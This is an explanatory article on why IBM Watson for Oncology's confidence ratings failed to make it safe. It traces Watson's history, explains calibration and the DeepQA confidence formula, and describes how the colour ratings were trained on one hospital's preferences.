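# Why built-in confidence estimation failed to make IBM's cancer AI safe, and how to judge the confidence of medical assistants today

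## IBM's cancer systems and what a confidence score is

Watson was a question-answering system that IBM built to play the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* and later sold, in altered forms, to hospitals. Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM began selling it around 2014 and had given it up by January 2022, after reports that some of its recommendations were unsafe. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, a 2019 study of novice and expert oncologists, describes its output as "confidence-ranked" treatment options. A confidence score is a system's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Medical assistants built on large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can also produce such estimates. A hospital that wants to rely on them has the same difficulty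 IBM's customers had, because the estimate comes from the system whose reliability is in doubt.

### From the quiz show to the sale of Watson Health

The IBM scientist David Ferrucci proposed Watson in 2006 to advance natural language processing, the field in which researchers program computers to recognise and analyse words. It had no medical purpose at first. In February 2011 it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest *Jeopardy!* champions, and the next day IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance and law. Ferrucci was more cautious, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), a New York Times history of the project. He told colleagues that his team had engineered Watson to identify word patterns and predict correct answers for a trivia game, and that it might well fail a second-grade reading test. They listened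 politely, and he left IBM in 2012.

IBM started with cancer. On 22 March 2012, it agreed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a specialist hospital in New York, to build a treatment adviser on Watson (Engadget, *Watson lends a helping hand to cancer research, partners with Memorial Sloan-Kettering*, 2012). The hospital named lung, breast and prostate cancer as the first applications in its own announcement. Mark Kris, one of the doctors leading the work, said the adviser was being built because 85% of cancer patients are treated outside specialised centres, and new findings can take years to reach their doctors.

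The first commercial version, Interactive Care Insights for Oncology, followed in February 2013. In the launch announcement, Memorial Sloan Kettering's *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, the partners said training started with 1,500 lung cancer cases and named two American medical practices as the first to test the product.

Most of the later customers were abroad. Hospitals in Thailand and India bought the system early, and The Cancer Letter's *21 Hospitals Around China Will Adopt Watson for Oncology* (2016) reported a large Chinese order that September. NS Medical Devices reported a sale to Gil Medical Center in South Korea. By July 2018, IBM claimed that 230 hospitals used the system and that it covered 13 types of cancer, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

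That article was a response to the second of two investigations by STAT, a medical news site. Scientific American reprinted the first, from September 2017, as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (the reprint's last lines wrongly say 2016, but the magazine's author page for the reporters, Ross and Swetlitz, has the right year). They found agreements with more than 50 hospitals on five continents, only two adopters in the United States, and no independent study of whether the product worked. Their second investigation drew on internal IBM documents about unsafe recommendations and training on invented patients. KFF Health News summarised it on 25 July 2018 in *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*. A year later, Korea Biomedical Review described the system as "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals.

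Sources differ on when Watson for Oncology ended. Lohr reported in July 2021 that IBM had shelved it and had discontinued a sister product, Watson for Genomics, at the end of 2020. *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) gives the end date as 7 January 2022. Both could be right if IBM first stopped selling the system and later switched it off for the remaining customers, but neither account describes these two steps. On 21 January 2022, the investment firm Francisco Partners announced that it would buy the data and analytics assets of Watson Health, IBM's health-care division (Francisco Partners, 2022). *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022) put the price at more than $1 billion. The published list of those assets does not include Watson for Oncology. Francisco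 Partners completed the purchase on 30 June and named the new company Merative.

Watson for Oncology is often confused with the Oncology Expert Advisor, a separate Watson project that MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked on with IBM. The Advisor was a bedside tool meant to read patients' electronic records and the cancer literature, then recommend treatment. It never became Watson for Oncology. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* explained in 2015 that there were "many different Watsons", and that Memorial Sloan Kettering and MD Anderson had each set out to develop their own. IBM also told STAT that the two efforts were separate. The Houston tool had trouble with doctors' notes, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its records system. Lohr reports that MD Anderson abandoned it in 2016, and a public audit found that the hospital had spent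 $62 million on it. STAT dates the formal end of the partnership to February 2017. An audit of the Houston project can't show whether Watson for Oncology gave good advice. The internal documents behind STAT's 2018 report, which are slide decks from the summer of 2017, concern only Watson for Oncology.

### A diagnosis at 73%

Three months after the quiz show, IBM demonstrated a medical Watson to the Associated Press. *'Jeopardy!'-winning computer delving into medicine* (FitzGerald, 2011) describes how the demonstrators gave Watson clues about a fictional patient with an eye problem, one at a time: blurred vision, a family history of arthritis, and a home in Connecticut. Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis (inflammation inside the eye) to Behçet's disease (a rare inflammation of the blood vessels) and finally to Lyme disease (a tick-borne infection common in Connecticut). Watson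 gave Lyme disease a confidence of 73%.

A doctor would want that figure because a bare answer of "Lyme disease" gives no hint of how well the evidence supports it. An answer at 73% leaves roughly one chance in four that something else is wrong, which is reason enough to order a blood test before choosing a treatment. Herbert Chase, a professor at Columbia University's medical school who was helping IBM prepare the system, said that a patient with a 95% chance of one disease still has a one-in-20 chance of another, and that doctors "often forget what's in that 5 percent". Watson also listed several diagnoses in order of confidence, which Chase thought would help doctors avoid anchoring, or getting too attached to their first idea.

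So the number looked like a safety feature. Nobody at the demonstration claimed that Watson was always right, and Chase recalled asking it which type of drug to use and getting a person's name. A system that makes mistakes can still be fairly safe if they come with low scores, because the doctor then knows when to doubt it. The demonstration could not test whether Watson's mistakes did. Whoever wrote the case had chosen the patient's disease, and even a real patient either has Lyme disease or does not, so no single case can show that 73% was the right figure and not 50% or 95%. Checking the figure requires a large group of patients who all received about the same score, and a count of how many had the disease.

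The session went on to treatment. Watson first suggested the antibiotic doxycycline, then switched to cefuroxime on learning that the patient was pregnant and allergic to penicillin. FitzGerald wrote that the treatment application worked much like the diagnostic one. That may be true of the software, but it is much harder to be confident about a treatment than about a diagnosis. Later tests can often confirm or refute a diagnosis, but no one can observe how a patient given one treatment would have done on another. The best choice also depends partly on things Chase conceded Watson would not know, such as the patient's appetite for risk. Martin Kohn, then IBM's chief medical scientist, told Lohr that he had recommended starting with something narrower and easier to check, such as predicting whether a person would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn said,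 and the cancer products recommended treatments instead.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. Suppose a system makes 100 treatment recommendations, each at 90% confidence. If the score is well calibrated, about 90 of them are right. If reviewers check all 100 and find that only 70 are right, the score overstates accuracy by 20 percentage points. An oncologist who believed the score would have expected about 10 bad recommendations but received 30.

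Discrimination is a separate property. It is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the score's actual values. The score in the example has no discrimination because every recommendation carries the same 90%, so the oncologist cannot use it to tell the 30 bad ones from the rest. If instead 50 recommendations carried 95% confidence, with 45 of them right, and the other 50 carried 85%, with 25 right, the average confidence would still be 90% and the total right would still be 70, so the overall gap would still be 20 points. But the score would now be informative, because recommendations in the higher-confidence group would be right 90% of the time and those in the lower group only 50%.

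Statisticians put a number on this by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and working out how often the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

(45 × 25 + ½ × (45 × 5 + 25 × 25)) ÷ (70 × 30) ≈ 0.74

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. With enough checked cases, an engineer can relabel the output so that the screen shows 90% where the system computed 95%, and 50% where it computed 85%. Relabelling can't fix a score that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a system that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which patient needs a second look.

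Abstention means declining to answer, or referring the case to a person, when confidence is below a threshold. With the threshold at 90%, the system in the changed example answers 50 cases and refers 50 to the oncologists, and the error rate among its answers drops from 30% to 10%. This gives the oncologists extra work, some of it unnecessary, since 25 of the referred cases already had a correct recommendation. In the original example, every score was 90%, so no threshold could have separated good advice from bad.

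Watson for Oncology did decline some cases, though on different grounds. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* reports that the system gave no recommendation for certain types of patient excluded by its manual, such as lung cancer patients with isolated metastatic tumours. IBM had fixed these exclusions in advance, so they offered no protection when the system got a supported case wrong. For supported cases, the system showed doctors treatments sorted into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red).

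### Where the score comes from and where it is used

All the arithmetic above assumes that someone knows which recommendations were right. A system learns what counts as right from training labels, the answers that people have marked as correct in the examples it learns from. For a quiz question, the label is the official answer. For a diagnosis, it might be a laboratory result. For a cancer treatment, it could be the drug after which similar patients lived longest, the one a guideline lists, or the one a particular doctor prefers. The system's confidence would mean something different depending on which of these it was trained on.

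Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. It can make a confidence score unreliable even if the score was accurate in its developers' tests. The 2026 review *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* gives an example from outside oncology, a commercial model for predicting sepsis, the life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had already deployed the model widely when Wong and colleagues tested it on a large group of American patients. It performed substantially worse than its developer had claimed, with poor calibration and many false alarms. The review's technical lesson is the shift between the population the model was developed on and the one it was tested on. The gap between training and use was wider for Watson for Oncology. Doctors at one New York hospital trained it, but much of its use was in Asia, where a cancer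 centre in Taipei told STAT that its patients often receive lower doses than American patients.

### What to ask of a score

The first step in judging a medical system's confidence is to find out what the number predicts. "90% confident" might mean that the patient will probably do well on the treatment, or only that the system's trainers would probably have chosen it. The meaning depends partly on how the system computes the number, who supplied its training labels, whether the labeled patients were real or invented, and how closely they resemble the hospital's own patients. A score may predict the trainers' preferences very accurately and still be a poor guide to safety.

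The tests are worth looking at only after that. It matters what the testers counted as a correct answer, because agreement with local doctors, agreement with a guideline and benefit to patients are different standards, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Many evaluations also don't test the system's confidence, because they report how often its advice was right without checking whether it was right more often when the system was more confident.

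Even when a score is sound, clinicians may ignore a low number or trust a high one too much, so the next step is to examine how doctors act on the system's advice. STAT found that doctors at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists on staff followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The last step is to choose a threshold, which means deciding how to trade off wrong recommendations against referrals. That decision requires error rates measured on the hospital's own patients and someone available to take the cases the system refers.

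## How Watson calculated its confidence

IBM's researchers described the quiz-show version of Watson in enough detail to show that its confidence predicted whether an answer would match the official answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue. *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (Gondek, Lally and colleagues, 2012), published the year IBM began its work on cancer, explains the last stage of DeepQA, Watson's underlying software. This stage combined hundreds of pieces of evidence about each possible answer into one percentage.

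### Finding and scoring candidate answers

Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and worked out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a country or a film. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works (it could not use the web during a game) and extracted several hundred possible answers, which IBM called candidates. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. If the search missed the right answer, Watson could not answer correctly, because the later stages only scored candidates already on the list. At best, it would give them all low confidence.

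Next, hundreds of programs scored each candidate. One might check whether it was the right type of thing, another whether its dates fitted the clue, and another how closely a passage mentioning it resembled the clue's wording. The researchers called each numerical score a feature. The scores had no common scale, and many were missing, since a program that compares dates can't produce a score when the clue contains none. The team therefore gave each feature a flag that recorded whether it was missing, so that Watson could also learn from which scores were missing. Better handling of missing scores raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points.

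Watson also compared each candidate with the other candidates for the same clue. For example, being a country is weak evidence for a candidate if most of the others are countries too, but strong evidence if it is the only one. For every feature, the software added a second version that measured how far the candidate was above or below the average for that clue.

Some candidates were different names for the same answer. "John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy" might each have had only part of the evidence, so none would have ranked as high as it should. Watson merged such candidates and pooled their features. For some features it kept only the best value. For others it added up the values from several passages, counting the best in full, the next at half, the one after at a quarter, and so on. Merging could turn a right answer into a wrong one, for example if Watson wrongly merged "J.F.K."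 with the airport named after him and then displayed the airport's name. To reduce that risk, it normally kept whichever name had ranked higher before the merger.

Watson could also count evidence for one answer towards a related one. One clue asked for the country that travellers reach through Sunan International Airport. Most texts connect the airport with the city of Pyongyang, so Watson found the strongest evidence for Pyongyang, even though it is not a country. Watson could count some of that evidence towards North Korea, the correct answer.

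This process ran in seven phases, each with newly fitted models. An early phase cut the list to 100 candidates and a later one cut it to five, so the last models only had to distinguish between the strongest candidates. Unusual clues, such as puzzles and questions about dates, had separate models.

### The formula

The models used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The team had also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently performed better. It calculates a candidate's confidence as

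f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_M x_M))

x stands for one candidate answer to one clue, and x₁ to x_M are its M features. Each β is a weight. If the weight is large and positive, a high value of that feature counts strongly in the candidate's favour; if it is negative, a high value counts against the candidate. β₀ is a fixed starting amount that applies to every candidate, and the constant e is about 2.718. The part in the inner brackets is a weighted total of the evidence, and the rest of the formula converts that total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. A total of 1 gives 73%, which is also the figure Watson attached to Lyme disease in the 2011 demonstration.

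IBM set the weights by training the system on about 25,000 old quiz questions. These yielded 5.7 million question-answer pairs, or roughly 230 candidate answers per question, and each pair had 550 features. Each pair was labeled correct or incorrect using an answer key that people had compiled by hand. The weights were then fitted to bring f(x) as close as possible to 1 for the correct pairs and 0 for the incorrect ones. A confidence of 80% therefore meant that about 80% of earlier candidates with similar evidence were correct according to the answer key.

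That reading holds only approximately, because the researchers were also tuning the system to win. Incorrect pairs outnumbered correct ones by about 94 to 1 in the main phases, and the team found that Watson did best when each incorrect pair counted for half. In a single model, this halving doubles the odds given to every candidate, so a true chance of one in three would appear as 50%. The finished system's error was smaller than that, as its record near 50% shows (below). But Gondek and colleagues chose the weighting for performance, and the performance figures they report depend on the order of the answers, which doesn't change when all the odds double.

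Watson scored each candidate answer separately, and nothing in the formula made the confidences for one clue add up to 100%. In the quiz system, two rival answers could both have had 60%. A doctor shown a list of answers with percentages could easily assume that they were shares of 100%.

### When to press the buzzer

A *Jeopardy!* contestant has to press a buzzer before the other two do to answer a clue, but can choose not to press it. IBM therefore measured both percentage answered, the share of clues the system chooses to answer, and precision, the share of those answers that are right. Raising the confidence threshold for answering normally lowers the percentage answered and raises precision.

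Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that have the same accuracy: each would get 40% of clues right if it answered all of them. The first has perfect confidence estimates. If it answers only the 50 clues out of 100 that it is most confident about, those include all 40 that it knows, so its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 80%. The second system's confidence estimates carry no information, so its precision is 40% however few clues it answers.

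The team usually summarized performance with Precision@70, the precision on the 70% of questions about which the system is most confident. If a system faces 100 questions and gets 56 right among its top 70, its Precision@70 is 80%. IBM aimed to exceed 80% while taking about three seconds per clue. Winning human contestants typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of those right. Over his 74 wins, Ken Jennings answered an average of 62% of the clues with 92% precision.

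IBM's existing question-answering system, PIQUANT, fell far short of this. On 500 old clues, it got 13% right overall and only 47% right among the 5% it was most confident about. Much of Watson's improvement came from finding better answers and evidence, but the way it combined the evidence also helped. Compared with a single round of logistic regression, the full sequence of phases and adjustments added 4.5 percentage points to overall accuracy and 5.9 to Precision@70, which measures accuracy on the clues Watson was most likely to answer.

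In a game, Watson buzzed when its confidence in its top answer was above a threshold, normally near 50%. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) explains that this threshold follows from the scoring rules, which add the clue's dollar value to a player's score for a right answer and subtract it for a wrong one. At 60% confidence on a $1,000 clue, buzzing gains $200 on average (0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000). At 40% it loses $200 on average, and at 50% it breaks even.

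The best threshold early in a game is in fact slightly lower, because staying silent gives the opponents a free chance to score. Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and N the change if the player stays silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs about G and also leaves the opponents their chance, so the total change is N − G. Buzzing at confidence c is worthwhile if

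c × G + (1 − c) × (N − G) ≥ N, which means c ≥ G ÷ (2G − N)

In simulations of ordinary human contestants, a $1,000 clue early in the game gave G = 3.25 percentage points and N = −0.96, which put the threshold at about 44%. Former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought even 50% was surprisingly low, and some objected loudly.

IBM kept the default near 50% anyway. Tesauro and colleagues thought this may have been prudent, partly because Watson "tended to be slightly overconfident" in that region. Answers with a stated confidence of about 50% were right slightly less than half the time, so the researchers had checked at least some of Watson's confidence figures against results. They also worried that Watson's wrong answers at this level often revealed the right one to its opponents.

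Watson's decision to buzz depended on the consequences of being right or wrong as well as on its confidence, so the confidence threshold for buzzing could change completely near the end of a game. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before the final round. The best threshold was zero, because a right answer would have put Watson out of reach and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than staying silent. With $23,000 against $13,000 and $6,600, and $2,000 at stake on the last clue, the best policy was never to buzz, however confident Watson was.

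When Watson uncovered one of the few "Daily Double" clues, it had to bet part of its score before seeing the clue, and then had to answer. It estimated its chance of being right from its results on earlier clues in the same category. In one practice game it had $11,000 and an estimated 75% chance of being right. The bet that maximised its chance of winning the game was about $9,300, but Watson bet $6,700 because the team had programmed it to be cautious, partly because the confidence estimates came from limited test data and might be wrong. If its estimated chance of being right had been 45%, the best bet would have been the $5 minimum. Across all Daily Double bets, this caution cut the average risk by nearly a third and reduced the chance of winning a game by only 0.3 percentage points.

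### Why it worked on television

Every old Jeopardy! clue had an official answer, so IBM's researchers could change one component, retrain Watson and test whether its answers and its confidence had improved. They ran more than 7,000 such experiments. Oncology, by contrast, often has no official answer to check against.

The clues in Watson's games also closely resembled the ones it had learned from, because they came from the same programme and had the same style. For the practice games, the producers supplied real episodes they had recorded but not yet broadcast. IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures, sound or spoken instructions from the host. This kept distribution shift small, whereas a hospital has far less control over which patients arrive.

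Mistakes in the game also did little harm. Watson made many of them and often lost, winning 47 of 73 practice games against ordinary contestants and then 39 of 55 against former champions. In the televised match it finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. A wrong answer lost Watson some points, and everybody learned within seconds that it was wrong. If Watson stayed silent, somebody else could answer, or the clue expired. In medicine, a patient still needs treatment when a system declines the case, and a wrong recommendation may not become apparent for months, if ever.

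Three months after the match, Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) noted that 80% confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on the show, but too little to rule out other diagnoses. The researchers knew that the quiz rules had shaped their measurements. In *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, Murdock and Tesauro noted that *Jeopardy!* rewards a right answer and penalizes a wrong one by the same amount, and that other measures might suit other fields better.

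### Medical exam questions

IBM next set out to adapt DeepQA to medicine, and *Watson* (Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues, 2013) presented a vision for a system to support doctors' decisions. The clearest published test of the confidence method on medical questions came later, in *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), which describes a research system that used Watson as a component to answer questions about patients. Its results are not evidence about the advice given by Watson for Oncology, a separate product that rated treatments for hospitals in three categories. IBM was working with a medical school in Cleveland to find out whether WatsonPaths could help students learn.

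Unlike most quiz clues, a question about a patient often can't be answered from a single document. In one of the paper's examples, a 63-year-old has a tremor at rest, an unexpressive face and difficulty walking, and the solver must say which part of the nervous system is most likely affected. The solver has to recognise Parkinson's disease and then recall that it damages the substantia nigra, a region deep in the brain. WatsonPaths extracted the findings from the description and asked Watson a series of smaller questions, such as which disease causes these symptoms. It also worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, for example by asking which diseases affect the substantia nigra. It then joined the answers into a network, using Watson's confidence in each answer as the strength of the corresponding link.

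WatsonPaths combined the links by treating each finding as independent evidence for a disease. Suppose a resting tremor points to Parkinson's with strength 0.8 and difficulty walking points to it with strength 0.4. Parkinson's fails to follow only if both links fail, so its probability is 1 − (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.88. If a link with strength 0.9 leads from Parkinson's to another conclusion, that conclusion has a probability of 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

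The arithmetic is sound only if each link strength is the right kind of probability, and the researchers admitted that it often was not. In their example, Watson might correctly have high confidence that fever is a finding in Lyme disease, but most people with a fever do not have Lyme disease. They built an alternative method that reasoned from diseases to symptoms, but it did not detectably improve accuracy.

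Lally and colleagues also lacked the training labels they needed. They wrote that good confidence "depends on having a representative set of question/answer pairs" for training, but WatsonPaths generated its smaller questions automatically, and nobody had a large, reliable answer key for them. The team tried to build one, found it very time-consuming, and got better results by using 1,039 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition for doctors.

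The borrowed questions were a poor match for WatsonPaths. Each had a single best answer, while a question such as "What causes hypertension?" has many. They also tended to give several facts about the answer, while WatsonPaths usually asked about one fact at a time. And they trained Watson to estimate whether an answer was correct, while the network needed an estimate of how strongly one finding pointed to another. So even in IBM's own research, the confidence method that worked on *Jeopardy!* no longer had matching training questions when it was applied to medicine. The team partly made up for this by adding another layer of learning, which adjusted the final confidences using patient questions with known answers.

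Those patient questions came from commercial test-preparation material for medical exams. Of the 2,190 questions, the team used 1,000 for training and 690 for development. They held out the other 500, of which 156 asked directly for a diagnosis, for the final test. They compared WatsonPaths with Watson on its own and with a baseline that counted how often each option appeared in passages retrieved by a text search.

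| System | Accuracy, all 500 questions | Confidence-weighted score, all 500 | Accuracy, 156 diagnosis questions | Confidence-weighted score, 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-search baseline | 30.6% | 42.9% | 41.0% | 52.1% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 75.3% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 81.8% |

Guessing would have scored about 20%, because most questions had five or six options. WatsonPaths clearly improved on Watson, though on the diagnosis questions the difference in confidence-weighted score was not statistically significant. WatsonPaths still got 260 of the 500 questions wrong. The test was also easier than medical practice in one respect, since every question came with a short list of options and a guarantee that exactly one was right. At this level of accuracy, WatsonPaths could have been used safely only if users could identify the wrong answers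 from its confidence scores.

### What the confidence-weighted score rewards

The confidence-weighted score looks like a direct test of that ability, but it tests only part of it. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts a system's answers from most to least confident, then works down the list:

score = (1 ÷ n) × (r₁ ÷ 1 + r₂ ÷ 2 + r₃ ÷ 3 + … + r_n ÷ n)

Here n is the number of questions, r₁ is the number answered correctly out of the first one, r₂ is the number out of the first two, and so on through the whole list. Each term is the share answered correctly up to that point, and the score is the average of those shares.

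If a system answers four questions and gets three right, its accuracy is 75%, but its score depends on where the wrong answer falls when the answers are sorted from most to least confident. If the wrong answer is third, the shares of correct answers so far are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score, which is their average, is 0.854. If it is first, the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the score is 0.479. If it is last, the score is 0.938, the highest possible with one mistake. A mistake lowers the score most when the system was most confident about it, which is sensible in medicine.

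But the confidence values affect the score only by setting the order of the list. Suppose the system in the example gave its four answers confidences of 99%, 98%, 97% and 96%, and the third was wrong. It would score 0.854 despite being badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97.5% and only 75% of its answers right. If it had given the same answers confidences of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it would have been badly underconfident and still scored 0.854. A doctor would treat an answer marked 97% very differently from one marked 20%.

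The measure's designers intended this. Voorhees explains in *Evaluating the Evaluation* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chose the measure for a 2002 comparison of question-answering systems in order to emphasise correct ranking. Entrants submitted 500 answers in order of confidence and did not have to attach percentages. One entry with 54.2% of its answers right scored higher than another with 58.0%, which had 19 more right answers, because it ordered its answers better. The aim was to find systems that could detect when they had not found the right answer, since a wrong answer is often much worse than none. Precision@70 has the same limitation because it uses confidence only to select the top 70% of questions.

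The score also mixes ranking with accuracy, which makes WatsonPaths' confidence look better than it is. If a system's confidence carried no information, the share of right answers at each point in the list would on average equal its overall accuracy, and so would its score. That score would be 42.0% for Watson and 48.0% for WatsonPaths. If every right answer were ranked above every wrong one, Watson's 210 right answers would score about 78% and WatsonPaths' 240 about 83%. Watson's actual score of 59.8% is 49% of the way from an uninformative ranking to a perfect one, and WatsonPaths' 67.5% is 55% of the way. Most of the 7.7-point gain therefore came from getting more questions right, and the rest from better ranking.

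Both systems' confidence estimates partly separated right answers from wrong ones, but far from reliably. The published results report accuracy and a confidence-weighted score. Neither shows how many of the answers marked 90% were right, which a doctor would need to know before acting on one.

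## Finding out what the oncology ratings were trained to predict

On *Jeopardy!*, Watson's confidence score was an estimate of how likely an answer was to match the official one. IBM promised oncologists something that sounded similar. *IBM case study*, a marketing document from January 2013, said that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering were training Watson to provide "individualized, confidence-scored recommendations". Watson would compare a patient's details with treatment guidelines, published research and other material, and show supporting evidence with each suggestion. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* also said that Watson generated a confidence level for each likely answer. Neither explained what would count as a correct recommendation.

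### Three colours instead of a percentage

The product that hospitals bought rated treatments green, orange (yellow or amber in some accounts) or red. Fortune (2016) described an IBM demonstration in which the ratings took account of the patient's other illnesses and of contraindications, conditions that make a treatment unsafe for a particular person. Accounts of the screen mention no percentage.

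A colour gives a doctor less information than a percentage would. If the colours were based on a numerical score, an option that barely qualified as green looked the same as one that qualified easily. Outsiders can't check how Watson assigned the colours, because its scoring algorithms "are confidential", according to *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019).

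Nobody appears to have published a calibration of the three ratings. To calibrate the green rating, someone would first have to state what share of green options should be right, such as nine in ten, then define "right" and count how many were. IBM does not seem to have publicly stated such a share.

The Korean results give a rough idea of how informative the colours were at one hospital. For 69 patients with colorectal cancer, the hospital's specialists chose a green option 32 times, an orange one 28 times, and something else nine times. The treatment they wanted was therefore only slightly more likely to be green than orange. These figures measure agreement with the specialists, not calibration. A fair comparison would also need the number of options in each colour, since a longer list is more likely to include the specialists' choice.

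Published definitions of green also differ. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, which had IBM employees among its authors, defines green as the approach that Memorial Sloan Kettering prefers. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a Chinese lung cancer study, defines green as a treatment with a strong base of evidence, and red as one with specific contraindications or strong evidence against it. An IBM illustration in The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* combines the two ideas, with Watson ranking treatments by supporting evidence that Memorial Sloan Kettering selects.

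The difference matters to a doctor in another country, because a famous hospital may prefer a treatment that has never had a good trial over one that has had several. Finding out which definition was closer to the truth requires looking at how the doctors taught Watson the colours.

### How the doctors taught the colours

The trainers worked case by case, and each case was a list of facts about a patient, such as the stage of the tumour, earlier treatments and other illnesses. The breast cancer module alone had 270 possible attributes, according to *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), an IBM-funded study from Thailand. The study describes the training cases as the system's "source of ground truth", meaning that they served the same purpose as the answer key for the quiz.

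Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, explained the procedure at a breast cancer symposium in 2017. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation* reports that a doctor needed five to seven minutes per case to tell Watson everything relevant. The doctors and Watson then each rated the possible treatments green, yellow or red. The team dreaded a "red-green" disagreement, in which one side recommended a treatment the other rejected, but yellow-green disagreements were the most common. For breast cancer, the hospital's experts scored Watson's options in more than 550 test cases, and IBM fed the scores back into the system.

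Seidman said the doctors sometimes concluded that "Watson got that one right and we got it wrong", so they were willing to correct the answer key. But they had also written it, so a mistaken belief that they all held would have gone uncorrected.

STAT's reporters watched one training session, on bladder cancer, for the investigation that Scientific American reprinted. Five IBM engineers met three oncologists, specialists in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. They discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that this seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, had not been associated with longer survival. Another was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, objected that "you don't know if something should be in green without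 evidence". She said that not every decision had a randomised trial behind it, but Watson required a colour for each option, so the doctors kept working through the scenarios and choosing colours.

Some of the doctors' choices that day had a large body of evidence behind them, but many did not. Once entered, a green rating based on several trials became the same training label as one based on a judgement call. Unless somebody also recorded the doctors' doubts, Watson could not learn them, and it could become very confident that the doctors would choose a treatment they were unsure about.

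The bladder cancer team planned later sessions with real cases from the hospital. Even those would not have taught Watson which treatments worked, because the training did not use the patients' outcomes. Scientific American reports that Watson's recommendations reflected the treatment preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, whether or not the patients in the cases had lived longer than similar patients. In September 2017, five years after the partnership began, the team still had to connect Watson's treatment choices with patient outcomes, according to Targeted Oncology's *IBM's Watson a Potentially Valuable Partner for Oncologists*.

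Seidman defended the use of preferences, calling it "a very unapologetic bias". He said the hospital followed clinical evidence where it existed, and that otherwise long experience was the next best thing to a randomised trial. A doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer may well do better with a specialist's opinion than with none. Guidelines also leave gaps. *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013) describes an early lung cancer prototype in which 11% of cases needed treatment for a dangerous secondary tumour before the guideline treatment could begin. The team used the hospital's own practice to fill in such details.

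That is a reasonable case for expert labels, but it means a green rating predicts what experts would choose. There is also a little evidence that Watson's ratings reflected Memorial Sloan Kettering's habits. In *Differential impact*, one of three American breast cancer specialists had worked there five years earlier. She chose Watson's green option in 84% of her cases, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could easily be due to chance in a study of that size (P = 0.1).

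Watson did not always predict recommendations well even at Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose doctors trained it. The ASCO Post cites early tests there in which Watson agreed with the hospital's recommendations for more than 90% of patients with stage I to III breast cancer, but for only 50% of patients with lung cancer.

### A recommendation without its reason

A doctor who doubts a confidence rating can try to check the reasoning behind it, but Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Busan, South Korea, found that he could not do this with Watson. He told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread there. Watson supported its advice with a study showing that the drug worked, but the patients in that study had cancer that had spread to the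 lymph nodes.

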